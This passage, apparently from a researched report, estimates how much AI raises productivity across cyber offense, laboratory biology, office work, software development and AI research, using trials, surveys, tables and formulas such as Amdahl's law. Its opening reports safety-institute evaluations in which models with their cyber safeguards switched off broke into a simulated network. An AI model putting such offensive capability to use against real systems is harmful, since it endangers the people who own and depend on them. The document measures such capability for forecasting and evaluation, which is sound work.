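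The same AI working alone never gained a foothold on an internal machine, so human help was still essential. Stronger models may not need it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke through AISI's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary users might not get the same help.

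Contests provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on a contest in which 73% of 120 teams with AI completed at least one challenge, against 46% of 958 teams without it. The ratio is 1.6, but teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to connect an AI agent to the contest may already have been more skilled or more committed. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, which fits the larger gains for novices in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues.

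### How the factor changes as the outcome becomes more real

Arranged by outcome, the biology results look like a steady decline:

| Study | Outcome | Participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers | Novices | 3.6 (2.4–5.3) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Plan score | Novices | 2.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Plan score | Doctorates | 2.0 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Plan score | Biologists | 1.7 |
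| Hong and colleagues, model | Typical laboratory task | Novices | 1.4 (0.7–2.6) |
| Hong and colleagues, observed | Three core tasks | Novices | 0.8 (0.2–2.6) |

The first and last studies are the easiest to compare because both gave novices leading models from mid-2025, so better AI cannot explain the higher uplift factor for test questions. Different baselines explain part of it. AI raised accuracy on the questions by about 12 percentage points, from a baseline of 5%, and success at growing cells by about 14 points, from a baseline of 55%. These gains are similar, but the uplift factors are 3.6 and 1.25. Odds ratios, which a high baseline does not cap, still differ, at 4.2 and 1.8. For the three laboratory tasks with baselines below 20% (assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA), the gain was at most about 6 points. The effect was therefore probably smaller in the laboratory,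 though by less than the gap between the uplift factors.

Plan scores do not belong on the same scale, since they are not success rates. The three Anthropic trials also had different participants and models from the others, so their position in the middle of the table may be a coincidence.

Comparisons within a single trial avoid most of these problems because the same people are using the same AI. In the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead on nearly every step but not in completing the core tasks. In the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices gained most at the beginning of an attack. In both trials, the benefit was clearer for early progress than for finishing, though chance could account for some of this because few people finished.

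The retest by Sperisen and colleagues shows that the decline is not universal. It is more likely to persist where a person must do the last steps by hand. A forecaster who needs an uplift factor for novices in a laboratory should start from 1.3 to 1.4, use at least the full interval of about 0.7 to 2.6, and raise its upper end for models newer than those of mid-2025. The two laboratory trials did not measure uplift for trained biologists, so the doubling that Righetti assumes for people with doctorates has not yet been measured in a laboratory.

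## What have studies of office work measured?

Growth forecasters need an uplift factor for office work in general, and they have often taken it from three studies of early AI models in writing, customer support and consulting. Acemoglu, for example, averaged the results for writing (40%) and support (14%). Surveys and payroll records from ordinary workplaces show much smaller effects on whole jobs.

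### Writing

Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes an online experiment from early 2023 with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. Professionals in the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

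The control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, an uplift factor of about 1.7. Grades were also 18% higher with ChatGPT, but multiplying the two gains into a factor of 2 would be a mistake, because a text graded 6 is not necessarily worth twice as much as one graded 3.

These figures measure the effect of offering ChatGPT. About 80% of the people offered it used it, and so did 10–20% of the control group. If the whole difference came from the additional users, each of them saved roughly 16 to 18 minutes.

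People who had scored poorly on the first task gained most. They saved about ten minutes, and their grades rose by one to two points. Those who had scored well saved as much time, but their grades stayed the same.

ChatGPT mostly did the work in place of the participants. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unchanged. Those who edited the text spent only about three minutes doing so after pasting it in. The people who used ChatGPT got no better grades than its raw output. The factor of 1.7 therefore measures how much time people save by handing over a short, self-contained task that requires no fact-checking or knowledge of a particular company.

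Noy and Zhang chose such tasks because anonymous workers had to be able to do them online. Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller gains in the real economy. When they contacted participants again two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

### Customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied support agents doing their normal jobs at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. This let them compare agents who already had the assistant with agents who were still waiting for it. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that the study covered 5,179 agents and that newer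 and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled gained little.

The gain in speed does not seem to have reduced quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) notes that average resolution rates and customer satisfaction barely changed. It also says the assistant likely passed on the best agents' practices to the others. If so, the uplift factor depends on how much skill varies within a workforce, and a team of experts would gain less than 14%. *Generative AI in Action* also reports a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, which found signs that AI can disrupt the way top agents work.

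Support agents spend most of their day on the kind of work the study counted, so the 1.14 estimate covers more of a worker's job than the 1.7 estimate does. However, it comes from one occupation at one company.

### Consulting, and a task that AI made worse

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on how to use it. About half worked on 18 small tasks involving a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had tested these tasks beforehand to make sure GPT-4 could answer them well from simple prompts.

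Consultants with AI reached the last of these tasks in 25% less time, an uplift factor of 1.33. Their answers received grades about 32% higher. They also completed 12% more of the tasks, but the control group's 82% completion rate left little room for improvement. The weaker half of the consultants gained more, though the stronger half also clearly benefited. This pattern is common but not universal. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of small entrepreneurs in Kenya in which strong performers gained from AI advice and weak ones tended to do worse.

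The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to develop. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance. The task's spreadsheet looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
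| Grade for coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Averaged over the two AI groups, the success rate fell by 19 percentage points, an uplift factor of 0.77. (The "19% less likely" in the abstract is the fall in percentage points; the relative fall is 23%.) The course lowered the success rate further, although the difference between the two AI groups was only weakly significant.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Consultants with AI worked faster, so both AI groups gave about as many correct recommendations per hour as the control group. But the group with GPT-4 alone gave 2.3 times as many wrong ones per hour as the control group, and the group that also had the course gave 3.7 times as many. Graders who did not know the correct answer found the AI groups' recommendations more coherent, so a firm that judged only speed and coherence would have recorded a gain.

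A forecaster cannot average the 1.33 and the 0.77, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks both within and beyond GPT-4's abilities. The average for a consultant's job depends on how much of the work is of each kind, which the experiment did not measure. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models may well solve the brand task.

### What the experiments left out

The writing and consulting experiments used tasks that one person could finish alone in minutes or hours. Participants didn't have to wait for a colleague, agree on a plan or answer for the result months later. Apart from the brand task, the work also suited AI unusually well.

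Study design seems to affect results across the wider literature too. *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025), a meta-analysis, found an average productivity gain of 17%, with some evidence of larger gains in experiments than in studies that compare groups without full randomisation. Results varied so much between studies that the 17% is a poor guide to any particular job. *Some Evidence on AI Productivity and Labor Markets* (Conversable Economist, 2026), which introduces a review by Fruits and Stout, calls the evidence "pretty thin", partly because the tools are so new and change so quickly.

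### Hours saved in ordinary workplaces

Since late 2024, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming have asked a representative sample of American workers each quarter how much time AI saves them. Those who used generative AI for their job in the past week estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Everyone else is counted as saving no time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts the saving at 1.4% of all work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The later figure is equivalent to an uplift factor of 1.02 across the workforce.

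The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found something similar in March 2026. It reports that 55% of workers had used AI on the job, and 70% of these had done so in the past week, or 38% of all workers. Of the past week's users, 25% said AI had saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four. Another 10% had saved no time and 3% had needed extra time. Taking the middle of each bracket, and six hours for the top one, gives an average saving of about two hours per user, or 1.9% of all workers' hours, assuming a 40-hour week. Workers answered almost the same question in both surveys, so the similar results don't rule out that they misjudged the saving in both.

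A third survey, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), found much larger savings for a minority. Of the 20,275 American workers it covered in the summer of 2026, 9% said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Averaged across all workers, the group's savings alone would be at least 1.8% of a 40-hour week, nearly as much as Bick and colleagues found in total. But the Census figures imply that only about 6% of workers saved more than four hours. Lazer and colleagues used a non-random online panel, and it may have attracted heavier AI users.

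In information and technology, 74% of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20% in hospitality and service. Because reported savings vary this much between industries, a single average is a risky uplift factor, and a forecast for a particular industry needs a figure from that industry.

The headcount also depends on whether a survey asks firms or individuals. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work. Large firms employ many people but count only once in a survey of firms, and some employees use AI even though their firm hasn't adopted it. Multiplying the number of workers by 18% would therefore probably give far too few users.

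### Pay, recorded hours and office activity

Denmark's administrative records allow a check that doesn't rely on workers' estimates. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, choosing 11 occupations in which AI chatbots seemed especially relevant. They linked the answers to records of jobs and pay. In a later version of the paper, they find no effect on earnings or recorded hours and rule out effects larger than 2% two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

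This result does not mean that AI saved no time. A salaried employee who finishes a report an hour early and starts on the next one has the same hours and the same pay as before. In a review of surveys from seven countries, including Denmark, the ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026) puts workers' reported savings at a few per cent of their hours. (The ILO is the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency.)

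Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran a randomised trial at 66 large firms, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025). The firms gave some of their workers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, for six months. The researchers could see how people used these programs but not the content of their work. Workers in both groups could also use ChatGPT, so the trial compares access to Copilot with whatever AI people already used, rather than with no AI.

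*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, found that workers with Copilot created modestly more Word documents and read their colleagues' documents more often. Neither change gives an uplift factor, since more documents may mean more useful work or just more text. Time in meetings is equally hard to interpret. If AI summaries make meetings more productive, people may hold fewer of them or move more work into them.

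### Why the results differ

| Result | Applies to | Uplift factor |
|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | One short writing task | 1.7 |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Tasks chosen to suit AI | 1.33 |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Support calls and chats | 1.14 |
| Bick and colleagues | All work hours, all workers | 1.02 |

Four causes could explain why large gains on tasks shrink to about 2% across the workforce: many workers don't use AI, those who do use it for a small share of their hours, people spend the saved time on something else, and some of the studies tested old tools.

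The American data separate partial adoption from limited use fairly well. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers used generative AI for work in a given week in mid-2026, and that workers used it during 6.3% of all work hours. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, they use AI for 16% of their work time. The hours saved equal about 34% of the hours in which people used AI, so AI made that work about 1.34 times as fast, almost exactly the factor for the consultants. Multiplying 0.392 × 0.16 × 0.34 gives a saving of about 2% of all work hours.

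If everyone used AI as much as today's users do, the saving would rise only to about 5.5% of hours. On a logarithmic scale, limited use among those who have adopted AI accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between 34% and 2%, and partial adoption accounts for the other third. The data do not show whether the remaining 84% of users' hours are unsuitable for AI or whether users haven't tried it for that work. As with the requests people chose to bring to Claude, forecasters should not apply the 1.34 to the rest of users' work.

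The experiments used older models than the workers surveyed in 2026, so old tools cannot explain why the experiments found larger gains. Old tools may still make every estimate too low for a forecast about current or future models. However, better models have not clearly increased the time saved per hour of use. Early in the American series, the hours saved equalled 34–39% of the hours spent using AI, about the same as now, so total savings grew because more workers used AI and used it more heavily. This comparison may miss gains from better models, because users may have moved on to harder tasks and the survey's top answer, "more than 4" hours, does not show how large the biggest savings were.

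How people use the time they save cannot explain the 2% either, because the survey asks how long the same work would have taken without AI. It can help explain why pay and recorded hours have not changed. In Denmark, they did not change even for intensive users and workers who reported large gains, so low use cannot be the whole reason. Workers may have taken on other tasks, overestimated their savings or produced more without being paid more, and the records do not distinguish between these possibilities.

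There is some evidence that people take on more work. RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the Danish study, reports that one in five users at supportive workplaces had taken on entirely new tasks involving AI, such as reviewing its output. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66% of workers at places where almost everyone uses AI said their employer now expected more of them, against 25% where only a few people use it. Demanding employers may also push harder for AI use, so AI may not have caused this difference.

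### What scientists and firms report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom use AI every day. On average, they said AI saved them almost seven hours a week, about eight times the average for American workers. This is an uplift factor of about 1.18 for a 40-hour week and 1.14 for a 50-hour week.

The scientists put most of the saved time back into research, but discoveries do not necessarily rise by the same proportion. They also reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that they spent a lot of time checking AI output. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* likewise describes AI as less helpful in the laboratory. Most of the researchers behind the survey work for Google or Google DeepMind, which have an interest in the result, and the scientists estimated the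 seven hours themselves. In METR's first trial, software developers misjudged even whether AI made them faster or slower.

Firms' answers are even harder to turn into a factor. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey. Among those who use AI in their work, 80% said it had made them more productive. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, and 6% said both that AI contributed at least 5% of that profit and that it brought significant value.

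The 80% and the 37% can both be true, because neither measures the size of a gain. An employee who saves ten minutes a week can truthfully report an improvement, but the firm's profit may not change if the employee spends that time on something customers don't pay for. Profits also depend on prices and on the cost of AI, which one in five respondents said had limited their organisation's use of AI. Such surveys also don't isolate recent models. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, points out that surveys by McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Deloitte ask about AI in general, including older machine learning.

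These surveys can show how many people use AI, since people know whether they use it, and which groups report more benefit than others. They are weak evidence for an uplift factor and even weaker evidence of what will happen. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, while 39% expected cuts in the year ahead.

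## Why do large gains on tasks become smaller gains in output?

AI speeds up individual tasks far more than it raises the output of workers and firms. This is partly because people use AI for only a small share of their working hours. But output can lag even where everyone uses AI heavily, because other steps in the work may stay slow and limit how much gets finished. People also change what they work on once AI makes some tasks faster, and the work they add may be worth much less than the time it would have taken without AI.

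### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes half of the work ten times as fast. Five of the hours shrink to half an hour and the other five stay the same, so the job now takes 5.5 hours. The whole job is 10 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. If AI makes a share *s* of the working time β times as fast, the job takes (1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ β of the time it used to take, so

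overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ β)

This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer scientist who in 1967 applied the argument to computers with several processors.

Even if AI did its half of the job instantly, the other half would still take five hours. The overall speed-up can therefore never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the work that AI speeds up. In this example, the limit is 2. A forecaster who knows only that AI makes its half between 10 and 1,000 times as fast can still put the overall speed-up between 1.8 and 2.0. The share matters more than the speed-up within it, because the limit rises to 10 if AI speeds up 90% of the work and to 20 if it speeds up 95%.

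### When people can change the mix of work

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing every kind of work in the same proportions. Often they can do more of whatever has become cheap. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For two kinds of work in amounts *x* and *z*, it is

output = (*a* × *x*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *z*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (ε − 1) ÷ ε

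Here *a* is the weight of the first kind of work and ε is the elasticity of substitution. If one kind of work comes to take 1% less time, people who divide their time to get the most output will do about ε% more of it relative to the other kind. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives how much total output then rises:

output with AI ÷ output without AI = ((1 − *s*) + *s* × β^(ε − 1))^(1/(ε − 1))

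At an elasticity of 0 this is Amdahl's law. At 1 it becomes β^*s*, which is the logarithmic version of Hulten's theorem. These are the results for two cases, with the limit for the first case if AI became infinitely fast:

| Elasticity | Half the time, 10 times as fast | Limit for half the time | A tenth of the time, 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.12 |
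| 1 | 3.2 | none | 1.17 |
| 2 | 5.5 | none | 1.40 |
| Infinite | 10 | none | 5 |

If the elasticity of substitution between the work that AI speeds up and the other work is below 1, the two are complements. Each is worth little without the other, so the gain in output has a ceiling however fast AI becomes. At an elasticity of 1 or above, there is no ceiling. If the elasticity is infinite, either kind of work can fully replace the other, and people spend all their time on the kind that AI speeds up.

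For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti put the elasticity of substitution between tasks well below 1. In their growth model, slowly improving human labour still limits output after machines have taken over most tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links, the tasks that hold back output.

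Amdahl's law also requires *s* to be the share of time that the work took before AI, but a survey of today's AI users gives the share it takes now. In the ten-hour job, the work that AI speeds up shrinks from 50% of the time to 0.5 ÷ 5.5 = 9%. Using 9% in the formula would give an overall speed-up of 1.09 instead of 1.8. With an elasticity above 1, the error is in the opposite direction, because people move time towards the work that AI has made faster. Cunningham points out that the elasticity can be worked out from the two shares, and it is below 1 if the share has fallen and above 1 if it has risen.

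All of these results assume that people can use the time they save to do more of the slow steps. That is realistic for someone who works alone. In a firm, the slow step may belong to a colleague with no hours to spare, so faster work on earlier steps only lengthens that colleague's queue. Amdahl's law is therefore not always a lower bound on a firm's gain in output.

### From lines of code to released software

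In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of a gain at one step of software development carries through to the next. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Developers write lines of code in files, save related changes together as a commit, propose commits to colleagues in a pull request, and eventually publish a numbered version of the project as a release.

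The researchers dated each developer's first use of AI from Microsoft's records and from traces that AI tools leave in public code. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption may have been using AI privately. The table gives the rise in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with the 11 weeks before it:

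| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The study's best-known results, for commits, projects and releases, are sums of gains measured in different groups of developers. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group showed a rise of 180%. The sum for releases also leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. Without those agents, commits rise by 145% and releases by 30%, so the gap remains large.

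To estimate the elasticity, Demirer and colleagues treated each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. If the previous stage's output rises by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, then

gain at the next stage = (θ × *A*^*r* + (1 − θ))^(1/*r*)

where θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it, and *r* depends on the elasticity as before. They fitted the formula to autocomplete alone, because it helps only with writing lines of code. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25. Starting from 228% more lines, the formula then gives rises of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the later stages, close to the measured values. With these parameters, even an unlimited supply of free code would raise releases by only about 9%.

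Interactive agents raised releases by about 20%, twice that limit, probably because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers.

A forecaster should not put Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 into Cunningham's formula, because they hold human effort at later stages fixed, while Cunningham assumes people can move their time between tasks. Suppose two kinds of work matter equally and AI makes one of them ten times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.25, output rises to 2.0 times its original level if people can move their time, but only to 1.26 times if they can't.

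### How much weight the GitHub results can bear

Developers chose when to start using AI, and may have started at the beginning of a busy period. To see how much this could bias the estimate, the researchers applied the same method to two tools without AI. Adopters of a paid GitHub subscription showed no lasting rise in commits. Among adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, commits rose 23%, though some of that may be a real effect of Docker. Even a bias of 23% could not explain a rise of 109%.

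The percentages are also averages across developers, so someone who makes one commit a month counts as much as someone who makes a hundred. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. Weighting each group by its commits before adoption gives a rise of about 70% in total commits, so multiplying all of GitHub's commits by 2.09 would make the forecast far too high.

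The figures for releases are the least certain. They cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which leaves out anyone who published their first software with the help of AI. For Claude Code, this group was 2,800 of about 17,000 adopters. Claude Code was also the only individual agent tool with a clearly positive effect on releases, at 29%. The effect builds up slowly, so 30 weeks may be too short to see all of it. The data also cover only public projects, while much commercial software is private.

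The researchers call their estimate of the elasticity suggestive. They assume the same two parameters at every stage and attribute the whole decline to human bottlenecks. But developers who can write code with little effort may also start projects they never intend to release, which would produce the same decline without any bottleneck.

### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also counted new software in four online stores. Before agents spread, 30,000–50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month, and in April 2026 about 100,000 did. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new Android apps recovered modestly after a long decline, and growth did not speed up on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

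In the three stores with usable data on ratings or downloads, total use of new software in its first three months did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%. For a forecast of new app use, the uplift factor is therefore about 1 so far, even though the number of apps has risen.

The new apps may be worse, or they may compete for a fixed amount of attention. Users may also need more time to find them, since the data cover little more than a year of agent use. A useful app might also replace one that people already had, leaving them better off without raising total use. Demirer and colleagues doubt this last explanation, because apps that suited people better should have found at least a modest audience.

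### A company that doubled its merged changes

Some firms have raised output at a later stage of the process. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, merged pull requests per engineer had risen 2.3-fold. The number each active developer wrote, merged or not, had risen 2.1-fold, from 21 to 44 a month.

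AI may not have caused the whole rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same months, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise occurred among all developers at once, possibly because better models and automated review helped everyone. They conclude that AI's effect is between 1.5 and 2.1 times. Two stricter methods gave estimates of only 1.14 and 1.18 for the effect of adoption. Neither estimate was significant at the 5% level, but these methods probably underestimate a gain that grows with use.

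The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Review could easily have become the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded by automating much of the reviewing. By the end, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from 19%. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though slower damage might not have shown up yet.

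These results are compatible with those from GitHub, where pull requests also more than doubled but releases rose by only about 30%. The study by He and colleagues did not measure releases or sales, so it cannot show how much the extra changes were worth. The company was also close to a best case. It set no limit on spending on AI tools, and the gain was about 44% in code projects begun since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant.

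### Three ways to measure uplift

Even without a bottleneck, a speed-up on the tasks people now do can exaggerate how much more they produce. METR separates three measures:

- The uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work that people did before they had it.
- The uplift on new tasks is how much longer the work they do now would take without it.
- The value uplift is how much more their whole output is worth.

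METR's simplest example is a programmer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes, and the programmer now writes four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5.

The value uplift lies between the two. Where exactly depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If the value of a day is the square root of documents × pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41. In the more extreme METR example given earlier, where AI makes code changes five times as fast, the three measures are much further apart:

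| Speed-up on pull requests | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |

The uplift on old tasks follows from Amdahl's law, since AI made half of the old day's work two or five times as fast. The value uplift is at least as large if the programmer chooses tasks well. With the twofold speedup, they could do 1.33 times as much of the old mix in a day, so they would switch to another mix only if it were worth at least that much.

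A similar argument gives the upper limit. Without AI, the programmer could have done two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours, but chose the old mix instead. The old mix was therefore worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, so the value uplift cannot exceed 1.5.

### Tasks that people do only because AI made them cheap

The gap between speed and value is widest for the "Cadillac tasks" that Cunningham and Whitfill describe, which people would not have done at the old speed. Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. Each review is almost 100 times as fast, and an eight-hour day seems to contain 16 hours of work.

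But Cunningham would not otherwise have spent eight hours on such a review, so it was worth less than a day of other work. Suppose it is worth as much as 30 minutes of that work. The day is then worth 8 hours and 25 minutes of other work, a value uplift of 1.05. The uplift on new tasks is 2, and the uplift on old tasks is 1 because the old day contained no literature reviews.

Cunningham and Whitfill show that the uplift on new tasks can exceed the value uplift by any factor. They suggest this could help explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth stays modest. The explanation also fits METR's survey, in which the median reported uplift was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value. Neither comparison proves it, since people may also overestimate how much faster they work.

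### When the ordering fails

The ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI was making them faster when it was making them slower. Suppose the programmer in the example makes the same mistake. A pull request takes 1.25 hours with AI instead of one, but the programmer expects a gain and moves two hours a day from documents to code. The programmer now finishes two documents and 4.8 pull requests a day. The uplift is 0.89 on old tasks and 0.85 on new tasks, and the value uplift is 0.77, lower than both.

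People may also choose tasks for reasons other than their immediate value. They may use AI where it doesn't yet help in order to learn how it works, or write more pull requests because their employer counts them. METR adds that there is no single correct way to divide work into tasks, so two researchers could estimate different uplifts for the same day's work.

The ordering also holds only if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, which is often not true when demand is limited. If a firm's customers would pay for only 20% more software, a team that can do its old work 1.33 times as fast cannot raise the value of its output by 33%.

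### Which measure belongs in a forecast

A forecast of total output needs the value uplift, because the baseline covers everything people produce. If only time measurements are available, the uplift on old tasks gives a cautious estimate and the uplift on new tasks an upper limit, provided the conditions above hold. Forecasters should not mix the two, as Tamkin and McCrory did when they took the speed-up on requests people now bring to Claude and applied it to shares of working time from before AI.

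A forecast of one kind of outcome needs the uplift in that outcome. In METR's first example, the number of pull requests doubles while the value of the programmer's output rises by 41%, so a forecast of pull requests needs a factor of 2 and a forecast of the firm's output needs 1.41. The GitHub totals give an uplift factor of 2.8 for commits but 1.3 for releases, so multiplying a baseline of releases by the factor for commits gives more than twice the right number. The same problem arises when analysts infer researchers' productivity gains from how much code they write.

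### When a forecast is too low

A forecast can be too low if it assumes bottlenecks that AI later removes. Suppose a software change takes three hours to write and one hour to review. If AI makes writing ten times as fast, the change takes 1.3 hours, a speed-up of 3.1. If AI then halves the review time, the change takes 0.8 hours, and the speed-up rises to 5. Halving the review time before AI sped up the writing would have given a speed-up of only 1.14. Speeding up one step can therefore raise output much more once the other steps are fast, and a forecast that extends today's gain in releases would miss this.

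There are signs that AI has begun to take over the later stages of software development. Agents raise releases by more than the model for autocomplete allows, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, by April 2026 AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were. Demirer and colleagues expect that the gap between commits and releases may narrow as this shift continues.

Firms can also relieve bottlenecks by reorganising. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people on the final stages, such as releasing and maintaining software. An elasticity estimated while human effort stays fixed does not account for such changes.

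New kinds of work can also make a forecast too low. Weights based on how people worked before AI leave out tasks that nobody did. This is harmless for Cadillac tasks, which people could have done but decided weren't worth the time. But if someone lacked the skill to do a task, we can't infer much about its value from their not doing it. A small clinic that needed its own scheduling software but could neither write it nor pay a programmer might gain a lot from an agent that can build it. Because the clinic's baseline rate is zero, multiplying it by any uplift factor gives zero, so a forecaster has to estimate the number of such new outcomes directly and add it to the product.

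## How much does AI speed up AI research?

Forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. The simplest ones multiply the number of researchers, human or AI, by each one's productivity, then divide the total by what the human researchers would have done alone. The result is a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 2, a company makes as much progress in one month as it would have in two months without AI.

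### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In March 2027 of its scenario, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer. AI 2027 counts these as 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast, which equals 1.5 million such programmers at normal speed. But the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because extra programming brings diminishing returns and other parts of research become bottlenecks.

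The group has kept checking and revising this forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this figure to about 75% using data up to July 2026.

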